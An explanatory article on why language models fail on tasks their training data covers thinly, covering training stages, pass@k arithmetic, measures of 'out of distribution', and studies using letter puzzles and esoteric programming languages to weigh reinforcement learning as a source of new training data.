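# Out-of-distribution failure in language models and reinforcement learning as a source of new training data

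## The argument and the training stages it relies on

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It gets most of its abilities from training on text that people wrote. Models tend to do worse on tasks that this text covers thinly, which researchers call out of distribution. The usual examples are long chains of reasoning and work with software tools. One proposed remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts such a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. On this view, the successful attempts are training data of a kind that people rarely wrote down.

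### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. At each position t in a text, the model outputs P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the sum of log P over the whole body of text. This objective rewards only good prediction, so whether a proof is valid or a program runs matters only so far as it helps the model predict the next token.

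*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of the process. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Some of this data was synthetic, and the team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining.

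Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective mix. The mix for the largest K2-Horizon model had about 1.9 trillion tokens, in sequences that grew to 512,000 tokens, and already included records of AI agents at work. Sizes vary considerably. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open model family, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and only 100 billion for mid-training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that their team at NVIDIA puts data for software agents at this stage because a whole code repository or a long history of edits can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, while pretraining usually uses sequences of 4,000 to 8,000.

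In most accounts, the next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a response worth imitating. People write some of these, but a stronger model often supplies them, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the company Thinking Machines, Lu (2025) points out that the student trains on situations its teacher gets into. Once the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in a situation its examples do not cover, and its errors compound.

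In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying ones it is given. Something scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. The *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Lambert's online textbook describes this loop in detail. Data produced by the current version of the model are called on-policy. The K2-Horizon team used this method to train five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged their parameters into one model.

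A "base model" here is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. For K2-Horizon that is the model at the end of mid-training, and in many academic experiments it is a model straight out of pretraining. The order of the later stages also varies. *RLP*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the dominant recipe as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the last stage. The K2-Horizon team did reinforcement learning first and finished with supervised fine-tuning, to close gaps that tests of the merged model had revealed, such as unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents.

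### Rollouts, verifiers and pass@k

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task. For a mathematics problem, it consists of the written reasoning and the answer. For an agent working in an environment, such as a code sandbox or a search engine, it also includes each action and the environment's output, and is usually called a trajectory.

A verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function V(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns 1 or 0. V compares the final answer with a known one in mathematics and runs unit tests in programming. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model to maximise the average of V over the training prompts and the model's own responses to them.

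Such a score takes little compute to produce, but it carries little information. In Lu's example, a student model answers 21 to an arithmetic question. The score shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the model did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. A check on the final answer will also accept an answer that is correct by luck despite bad reasoning.

Whether the verifier has anything to reward depends on how often the model succeeds. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. Take a single problem that the model solves with probability p on any one attempt. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

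pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.02 the results are:

| Attempts (k) | Calculation | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.98 | 2% |
| 16 | 1 − 0.98^16 | 27.6% |
| 128 | 1 − 0.98^128 | 92.5% |

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training often uses far fewer attempts per problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained with groups of eight, and at the same 2% success rate about 85% of such groups would contain no success.

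The formula applies to a single problem, but a benchmark contains many problems of differing difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines a benchmark's pass@k as the average of its problems' pass@k values, which generally differs from the result of putting the average p into the formula. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0. The average p is still 0.02, but pass@128 is just under 50%, because the problems with p = 0 are never solved. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) works out a less extreme case, in which success rates spread smoothly between 0 and 1. The share of unsolved problems can then fall as a power of k instead of exponentially. In that case, halving the share requires multiplying the number of attempts by some factor, whereas for a single problem a fixed number of extra attempts (about 34 at p = 0.02) halves the chance that it remains unsolved.

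In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, gives the usual method. Researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked from the n without replacement are all failures. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives an unbiased estimate. Replacing p in the formula with the measured success rate c/n gives values that are consistently too low.

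Pass@k at large k is also the usual way to estimate a model's coverage of a task, meaning how much probability the model gives to correct responses. It is a poor guide to usefulness, because someone with 128 answers and no verifier can't tell which one to trust.

### Who has argued for it

The best-known statement of the argument is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used or soon will use most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has found yet. They conclude that "a new source of data is required". They think it has to come from the agent's own interactions with an environment,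 because only then does the data improve as the agent does, while "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped".

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a good example for their argument because human proofs were scarce and the proving system could mechanically check new ones. It is also an easy case, since few other tasks have such a dependable check. For those tasks, Silver and Sutton propose "grounded rewards", measurements taken from the world, such as exam results for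 a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for a climate project. They report no test of this proposal and give no figure for their claim that progress from human data is slowing.

Silver and Sutton have since started companies based on such ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's startup, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time. Sutton does not support every kind of generated data. The page for Sequoia Capital's interview with him and his co-founder Khurram Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, quotes the pair as calling synthetic data "a big mistake".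 Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning from what happens to it, which is different from using reinforcement learning to fill a dataset for the next model.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) attribute out-of-distribution failure to pretraining itself. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, their position paper from MIT and Harvard, argues that next-token prediction ties a model's reasoning to its knowledge. A model can lower its prediction error by learning correlations between nearby tokens, and it need not learn the procedure that produced the text. From many lines like "5+3=8", it may learn which kind of symbol follows which without learning to add. They think most internet text encourages this because it is "passive data", which records the result of someone's reasoning but omits the steps. For example, "3×4=12" is passive, while "3×4=4+(4+4)=12" shows a method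 that works for other numbers too. Text that shows the steps is scarce, and the paper proposes using reinforcement learning to generate it.

Han and colleagues tried to separate reasoning from knowledge by giving six models simple programming tasks in two obscure languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. The prompts contained the full rules of the language and worked examples. Average accuracy was about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, did far better than the rest in Brainfuck. With one example in the prompt, it printed two-letter words correctly 71% of the time, against 2% for GPT-4o. It had no such lead in Befunge, and it scored only 1% on sorting five elements. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

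Han and colleagues go further than the usual remedy and propose training models to reason by reinforcement learning from scratch, because they suspect that a model which first learns to imitate will later explore too little. They cite AlphaZero as a precedent, since it started from random play and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from human games. They tested the idea on a 9×9 Go board. The player trained from scratch won 66% of games against one that had imitated experts before reinforcement learning, and 92% when a stronger penalty kept that opponent close to its imitation stage. They concede that the two could end up equally good with no penalty and unlimited training, so the penalty may explain as much of the result as the imitation does.

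Their test on a language model bears even less directly on pretraining. They trained a small model, Qwen 1.5B, to pick out perpendicular vectors. Reinforcement learning alone raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%. But both versions started from a model that had already had ordinary pretraining, so the experiment did not test the central hypothesis.

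Han and colleagues accept that training a language model by reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible for now, since random strings of words almost never solve a problem. They suggest starting with synthetic tasks that use a much smaller vocabulary. Other researchers have looked for a compromise. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and earns a reward if the prediction is right. *RLP* applies a similar method during the last phase of pretraining and bases the reward on how much the reasoning helps predict the text that follows.

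### The five claims

The argument for reinforcement learning as a source of new training data can be divided into five claims, each open to a separate doubt. Neither Silver and Sutton nor Han and colleagues present it in exactly this form.

1. Models fail on tasks where their training data are thin. The scores in Brainfuck and Befunge fit this, but o1's lead in Brainfuck raises the possibility that the other models lacked practice in reasoning more than they lacked text about the language.

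2. Human text is thin on worked reasoning and on action. Singhal and colleagues say that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, yet the commit histories, code reviews and build logs that they collected do record a great deal of human work in progress.

3. Reinforcement learning produces checked examples of what is missing. Yue and colleagues found that base models could already produce the correct solutions if sampled often enough, in which case the examples may hold little that is new.

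4. Training on these examples makes such tasks familiar, so that the model comes to handle them reliably. Zhou finds that the same training can also wipe out rare correct solutions, leaving a model that solves fewer problems than before when it gets many attempts.

5. The benefit spreads beyond the tasks trained on. Even Han and colleagues, whose proposal depends on it, allow that skills learned on synthetic tasks may not carry over to natural language.

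## What out of distribution means for a model trained on the internet

To test whether models fail on tasks that their training data barely cover, researchers need a way to identify those tasks. The standard statistical definition of "out of distribution" works poorly for a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text, so researchers use several substitutes, which can give different results for the same task.

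### The classical definition

Under the classical definition, a test is out of distribution whenever its pairs of inputs and correct outputs come from a different probability distribution than the training pairs. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in distribution, but requests from ordinary users are not, because they are more colloquial and use words with different frequencies. Any statistical difference counts, however small, so knowing only that a test is out of distribution is a weak guide to whether a model will fail it.

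Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the effect of the change on a model f as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ_{P→Q}(f)

where R is the average error under each distribution and Δ is the price of moving from one to the other. The size of Δ depends on what changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule P(Y | X) that links them to correct outputs stays the same, as when a translator moves from treaties to text messages. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. If a country amends a law, for instance, the same legal question has a new answer.

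The worst case is a difference in support, which is roughly the set of inputs with positive probability. Suppose Q produces inputs from some region A where P produces none. Two versions of the test problem can then agree everywhere outside A and require opposite answers inside it. Both versions have the same training data, so a learner that sees only those data behaves the same way in both and must be wrong on A in at least one. No algorithm can avoid this error without an assumption that connects Q to P. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a model that copes with one kind of shift may not cope with others.

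### Secret corpora and new text

For a language model, the training distribution P is a mixture of many sources, and outsiders rarely know which sources or in what proportions. K2-Horizon and Olmo 3 are exceptions. Zhao notes that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Some researchers use open corpora as a stand-in for secret ones. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, measures the overlap between its test material and the training data of open models. It extends the argument to closed models, which assumes that their developers collected similar data.

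Publishing every corpus would not solve the problem, because almost every long text is new in its exact wording. If a writer has ten plausible choices for each token, a 20-token passage has 10^20 possible forms. A corpus of 15.1 trillion tokens, like the one for the largest K2-Horizon model, has room for at most 1.5 × 10^13 passages of that length, or about one in 6.6 million of the possible forms.

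The idea of support is therefore of little use here. If P means the exact texts in the corpus, nearly every prompt longer than a few words falls outside it, including many that models handle well. It is hard to name anything outside P if it means the whole process by which people write, since somebody could have written any example we chose. Support is no more useful when applied to the model's own distribution. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text that the sampling rules allow also has a positive probability, even if it is far too small to matter.

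A benchmark may also contain very little that is new even if its wording appears nowhere in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for "semantic duplicates" of test problems, meaning training items worded differently but similar enough in logic that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They took all the post-training datasets and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, used an embedding model to find the items closest to each test problem, and had a second model judge which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained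 a function that did the same thing by a different method. Developers usually look for such overlap by matching strings, but no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

### Frequency in the corpus

When a model's training corpus is public, the most direct way to estimate whether a task is out of distribution is to count how often the task, or the words in it, appear in the corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts any string in corpora of up to trillions of tokens, in under 20 milliseconds on average.

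Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did an early study of this kind with GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, and how often pairs of terms occur within five words of each other. They then computed a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

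With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 36% of multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for frequent numbers than for rare ones. It got 88% of addition problems right, with a gap of 17 points. Its accuracy at multiplication differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, though a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with either. But even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the training data, so the study compared common terms with very common ones. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may explain only part of the gap.

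*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of a task that are equally complex but differ in how often people write about them. One task was to decode a message by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 decoded the first correctly but turned the second into an unrelated sentence. It translated sentences into the most common variant of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%. The probability of the answer also mattered. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. The frequency of the task can't explain this difference, because the task is the same in both cases.

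These results come from models that are now several generations old. Newer work tracks the effect during training. *Pythia* (2023), a study of models saved at many points during training, counted only the text that each saved version had already seen. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, applied the same kind of count to questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France is mentioned about three times as often as Brazil in the training data of OLMo-2, an earlier family of Olmo models, but Brazil is larger. At each point in training, the researchers fitted a regression to predict the model's choice from how often each name had occurred, which name came first in the question, and the true sizes.

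Small models that Chan and colleagues trained from scratch chose names first by frequency, then by position, and finally by the true values. They reached the last phase when worked examples of the task made up 0.1% of the training data, but not when they made up 0.01% or less. When the team changed the data so that all the names occurred about equally often, the frequency phase weakened and correct answers appeared earlier. This is causal evidence for the effect of frequency, which a correlation between counts and accuracy cannot provide. Even late in training, the small models did better when the right answer was the more frequent name.

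The OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries' areas. The 13-billion model learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. The evidence for these models is only correlational. Much the same text was enough for the larger models but not the smaller ones, so whether data are "thin" depends on the model as well as the corpus.

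Other recent studies show that the apparent effect of frequency depends on what is counted. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses document counts for Olmo 3 7B to predict how well a linear function can recover a fact, such as a singer's band, from the model's internal state, which is a different measure from the model's accuracy. The correlation was 0.57 for the frequency of the object (the band) but only 0.14 for the frequency of the subject (the singer), so counting only subjects would have suggested that frequency hardly matters. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) reports no significant correlation, with scattered exceptions, between the frequency of 41 linking words and how well models draw inferences from them. Linking words are generally common, so the test included few rare cases that could have revealed an effect.

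### Likelihood under the model

If the corpus is secret but the model's probabilities are available, researchers can measure how much a text surprises the model. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean the text was less expected.

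Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a task is to a model, because it measures the familiarity of one particular solution, including its style, and a task can have many solutions. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, under a small model that was the starting point for reinforcement learning. Two stronger models wrote the solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, perplexity was 8.76 on problems that neither the starting model nor its trained successor solved, and 1.70 on problems that only the starting model solved. For DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the figures were only 1.82 and 1.24. The starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek-R1's style was already familiar to it. Hard problems may also need unusual reasoning, which makes it difficult to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

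Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can also be low for a program the model is very unlikely to produce. Suppose a correct program has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is 1.11, which suggests very familiar text, but the probability of producing that exact program is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. The model may also succeed by writing a different correct program, but perplexity on this one doesn't measure how likely that is. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found in a graph-reasoning task that further training could improve a model's average fit to the data while reducing its chance of success over many samples.

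### New combinations, greater depth and new surface forms

Another approach is to build novelty into the test, for example by combining skills that a model has separately. Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" with "#" in some addition problems, so that GPT-J-6B had to infer the operation from worked examples and then carry it out. With two examples, accuracy fell from 88% to 8%, and sixteen examples raised it only to 26%. The model could add, but not reliably when it also had to work out what the symbol meant.

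This measure is flawed because researchers choose what counts as a skill. A list of 1,000 skills has about 166 million possible sets of three, and most of them will be new to a model trained on any corpus, including many that cause it no difficulty. If the skills on the list are broad, such as "programming" and "logic", hardly any combination is new.

Depth and length are easier to measure. Researchers can grade synthetic problems by the number of operations they require and keep the longer ones out of training. But a model may fail on longer problems even when every step is familiar. If it performs each step correctly with probability 0.98, and errors are independent, it finishes 10 steps without an error 82% of the time but 100 steps only 13% of the time. To establish that length itself is the problem, researchers have to show that accuracy per step also falls. Long tasks do create new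 situations in another way, because an agent's own mistakes can lead to states that no demonstration contains.

A test can also change only the surface of a task, such as its spelling or format. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on generated children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then added errors to its input that were almost certainly new to it. They also tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. With errors in 5% of the words, scores fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model.

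*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes language models as fairly resilient to mild changes in input but liable to fail abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language. The typing-error results don't fit this description well. GPT-4o mini had a large loss at a 5% error rate, then a smaller one, of 6 points, when the rate rose to 75%. The share of altered words is evidently a poor measure of distance. Typing errors are also probably not out of distribution for models trained on web pages, which are full of them, and an error in an important word can remove information needed to answer the question.

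Suresh and colleagues looked for a better measure inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of features. They treated an input as unfamiliar if the autoencoder needed many features, needed rarely used ones, or rebuilt the activity badly. In the small model, putting an error in every word raised the number of active features by almost 30%. But the autoencoder they used for Llama was trained on a million chat conversations, so its score reflects distance from those conversations, which may look quite different from Llama's pretraining data.

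### Coverage and the effective distribution

The remaining measure is coverage, which depends only on how often the base model succeeds, not on the corpus. Let s(x) be the base model's chance of solving task x in one attempt. Wu and colleagues call x accessible at resolution ε if s(x) > ε.

Chen and colleagues define a related quantity by comparing a model π̂ with the distribution π that produced its training data:

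Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from the data distribution π. The formula gives the share of such responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under π. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for picking the best of roughly N samples to work well, if the data distribution itself contains good responses. Nobody can compute the value in general because π is unknown, but sampling repeatedly and checking the responses with a verifier doesn't require knowing π.

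The effective distribution is the set of responses that a model produces often enough to matter in practice, and it needs an explicit threshold. A convenient one is 3/N, where N is the number of samples that someone can afford. If the correct responses to a task have a total probability of 3/N, the chance that at least one appears in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − 3/N)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

For N = 1,000, the threshold is 0.3%. It has to apply to the total probability of a class of responses, such as all correct ones, because almost any single long response is too improbable to pass. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 samples without a success show with 95% confidence that s(x) is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

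Whether a task counts as outside a model's effective distribution can depend on N, the number of attempts allowed. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model answered 12% of questions correctly with one attempt and all of them within 2,048 attempts. The prompt, the sampling temperature and the strictness of the verifier also matter because they affect s(x), so a claim that a task is outside the distribution is incomplete unless it specifies them.

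### One task under every measure

A model might be asked to write a Brainfuck program that sorts five numbers. Programming courses teach sorting, but Brainfuck has only eight single-character commands, none of which compares two numbers, so even a comparison takes a loop.

| Measure | In or out of distribution? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support of P | Undecided | The exact program may be missing from the corpus, but people could have written it. |
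| Frequency | Both | Sorting is common, Brainfuck is rare, and the two together are rarer still. |
| Likelihood | Depends on the unit | Single symbols may be easy to predict while a whole correct program is very improbable. |
| New combination | Probably out | The program needs a familiar algorithm and an unfamiliar set of commands. |
| Depth | Out, relative to Python | Each comparison takes many more steps. |
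| Surface form | Out, but not only on the surface | The basic operations differ as well as the symbols. |
| Success over N samples | Depends on N | A model that succeeds 1% of the time passes the 3/N threshold at N = 1,000 but not at N = 100. |

These answers suggest different remedies. If the model lacks information about the language, a manual in the prompt might be enough. Han and colleagues included the full rules in their prompts, and most models still did badly, which suggests that missing information was not the whole problem. If the difficulty is depth, practice with long programs in any language might help. If the model already succeeds 1% of the time, reinforcement learning can reward those successes. EsoLang-Bench, a benchmark of programming problems in languages like this one, combines several of these difficulties, so a low score on it does not show which one is responsible.

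### Whether the label is circular

Critics can object that people often call a task "out of distribution" only because a model fails at it, and then cite the label as the reason for the failure. No result could count against this explanation, because if the model had succeeded, they would have called the task in distribution.

The objection is right when low coverage is used to explain a model's failure. Coverage is a success rate, so the explanation only restates the failure. The objection is weaker against corpus counts, because predictions based on them can be wrong. McCoy and colleagues predicted in advance which version of each task GPT-4 would do worse on, and the null result in *WUGNECTIVES* shows that a count can fail to predict accuracy.

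An independent measure has to come from the training data or from the way the test was built, and researchers have to choose it before they look at the scores. They also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty, since rare tasks are often harder for everyone. The best evidence comes from changing the data and checking whether performance changes too, as Chan and colleagues did with the frequency of country names. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a comparable test with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the problems raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicate texts in the corpus barely changed accuracy. Data on a related topic were evidently not enough, so a useful measure would have to count examples of the task itself.

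That is difficult to do at scale. The model that Spiesberger and colleagues used as a judge missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem contained the other. The definition of a duplicate also reintroduces some of the circularity, because it depends on what a learner could solve after studying the first problem, so more pairs count as duplicates for a better learner.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) partly addresses the problem of secret corpora with a regression that estimates how often a term occurred in a model's training data from the model's internal representations. The regression is fitted on a model with public data and then applied to another model without using any counts from that model's data. So far it estimates the frequency of terms and pairs of terms, not of tasks. The inputs tried also include accuracy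 on test prompts, and an estimate based on accuracy can't independently explain accuracy.

Coverage is still useful for predicting how much there will be for reinforcement learning to reward. This use isn't circular, because the prediction is about a later training run. But low coverage doesn't show whether the cause is too little training data, long chains of steps or an unfamiliar format.

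## Evidence from reasoning tasks

Researchers can choose all the training data for a small model, but not for the large public models that most people care about. Two studies of failure on unfamiliar tasks therefore use different methods. One trains small models on letter puzzles, and the other tests large public models on ordinary programming problems in rarely used languages.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

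In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They suspected that these steps mostly imitate reasoning in the training data. If so, accuracy should fall as test problems become less like that data. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so that no web text could get into the training data.

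The puzzles use two operations on strings of letters. The first, f1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The second, f2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. In most puzzles the model has to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string. For APPL with f1 and then f2, it should write NCCY and then CCYN. The main score counts a response as correct only if the whole chain is exactly right.

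| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| f1 then f1 | the same | 100% |
| f1 then f1, f1 then f2, f2 then f1 | f2 then f2 | 0.01% |
| f1 then f1 | f1 then f2 | 0% |
| f1 then f1 | f2 then f2 | 0% |

The two zeros at the bottom tell us little, because a model that has never seen f2 cannot know what the symbol stands for, so any learner would fail. The 0.01% is more interesting because that model was trained on f2 in both positions. When the team held out f1 followed by f1 instead, the model always got the intermediate string right but almost always got the final answer wrong. In one example, a model trained only on f1 followed by f2 had to apply f1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then applied f2 instead of f1 and answered HFCU.

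However, the training data was consistent with this mistake. With f1 then f1 held out, every training puzzle that began with f1 ended with f2, so "after f1, do f2" fitted the data as well as "do what the prompt lists". The models learned the narrower rule, which is still a failure to generalise, but training on only three combinations did little to favour the broader one. A model trained on thousands of combinations might do better.

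Models could also reach a correct answer through a wrong chain. The two operations give the same result in either order, and models trained on one order got every answer right but every chain wrong when tested on the other. Zhao and colleagues then added a third operation, which reverses the string, so that order mattered. Models trained on f2 followed by the reversal scored 0% on the opposite order, for both answers and chains.

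Changing the length of the strings was just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model returned a four-letter answer. Joining the four-letter training examples together and cutting the result into segments helped, but padding each example to a fixed length did not. Inserting, deleting and replacing tokens in the prompts also reduced accuracy, which fell steadily as the share of altered tokens rose. Some of that loss comes from missing information rather than unfamiliarity, as it does with typing errors.

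Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound on test error:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R̂_train is the average error on n training examples, B is the largest possible error, and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. Because it is an upper limit, it can guarantee low error near the training data but can't show that error will be high far from it. When the test combinations never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The evidence for the argument therefore comes mostly from the puzzles.

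The models quickly learned the missing combination after fine-tuning with examples of it mixed in at a ratio of 0.015%. The improvement was smaller for strings that were further from those in training. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch, since every new gap would need its own examples. The result is fairly encouraging for the proposal to generate data by reinforcement learning, because a few correct examples may help a lot if the model can produce them at all.

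The team then fine-tuned two public models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the puzzles and ran the same tests. Both scored 100% on the trained combinations. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step puzzles, neither model could solve one-step puzzles, and the higher score on three-step puzzles was Qwen's 0.26%. Altering 5% of the prompt cut accuracy to 32% for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

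These results show that narrow fine-tuning produces narrow behaviour, even in a model with broad pretraining. They are weaker evidence about the public models themselves, because fine-tuning gave those models about 3 million examples, counting repeats (24,000 batches of 128), that always required exactly two steps. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at random, presumably because they hadn't learned what symbols such as "[F1]" stood for. A prompt explaining the operations in plain English would have been a fairer test of what they could already do.

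### Older tests on public models

Several earlier studies changed familiar problems and found that models' accuracy dropped sharply. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and did far worse with longer numbers. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested "counterfactual" versions of common tasks, and GPT-4 was much worse at addition in base 9 than in base 10. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), adding one irrelevant sentence to a school mathematics problem lowered scores by up to 65%, but by only about 17 points for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. Models have since proved research-level theorems, so the old scores are weak evidence about current systems. Changing one feature of a problem at a time is still a useful method.

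### The same problems in rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on the same problems in different programming languages. They wrote 80 short exercises, in four tiers of 20, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed at most two in either language.

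The team then asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. A Brainfuck program moves a pointer along a tape of numbers. Befunge-98 commands sit on a grid, and the program can run across it in any direction. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda programs combine a few basic functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. GitHub lists 684,596 repositories tagged Python but only 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. The team used these counts as a proxy for how much of each language is in the models' training data, which developers don't disclose.

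Each prompt included documentation for the language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The experiment tested the four models above and OpenAI's o4-mini. With no worked examples, their scores ranged from 0% to 6.2%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. The most useful addition was feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. After each failure, the model received the expected and actual outputs and could revise its program up to five times. GPT-5.4 reached the best score this way, 11.2% in Befunge. Adding a second model as critic or planner did not improve accuracy.

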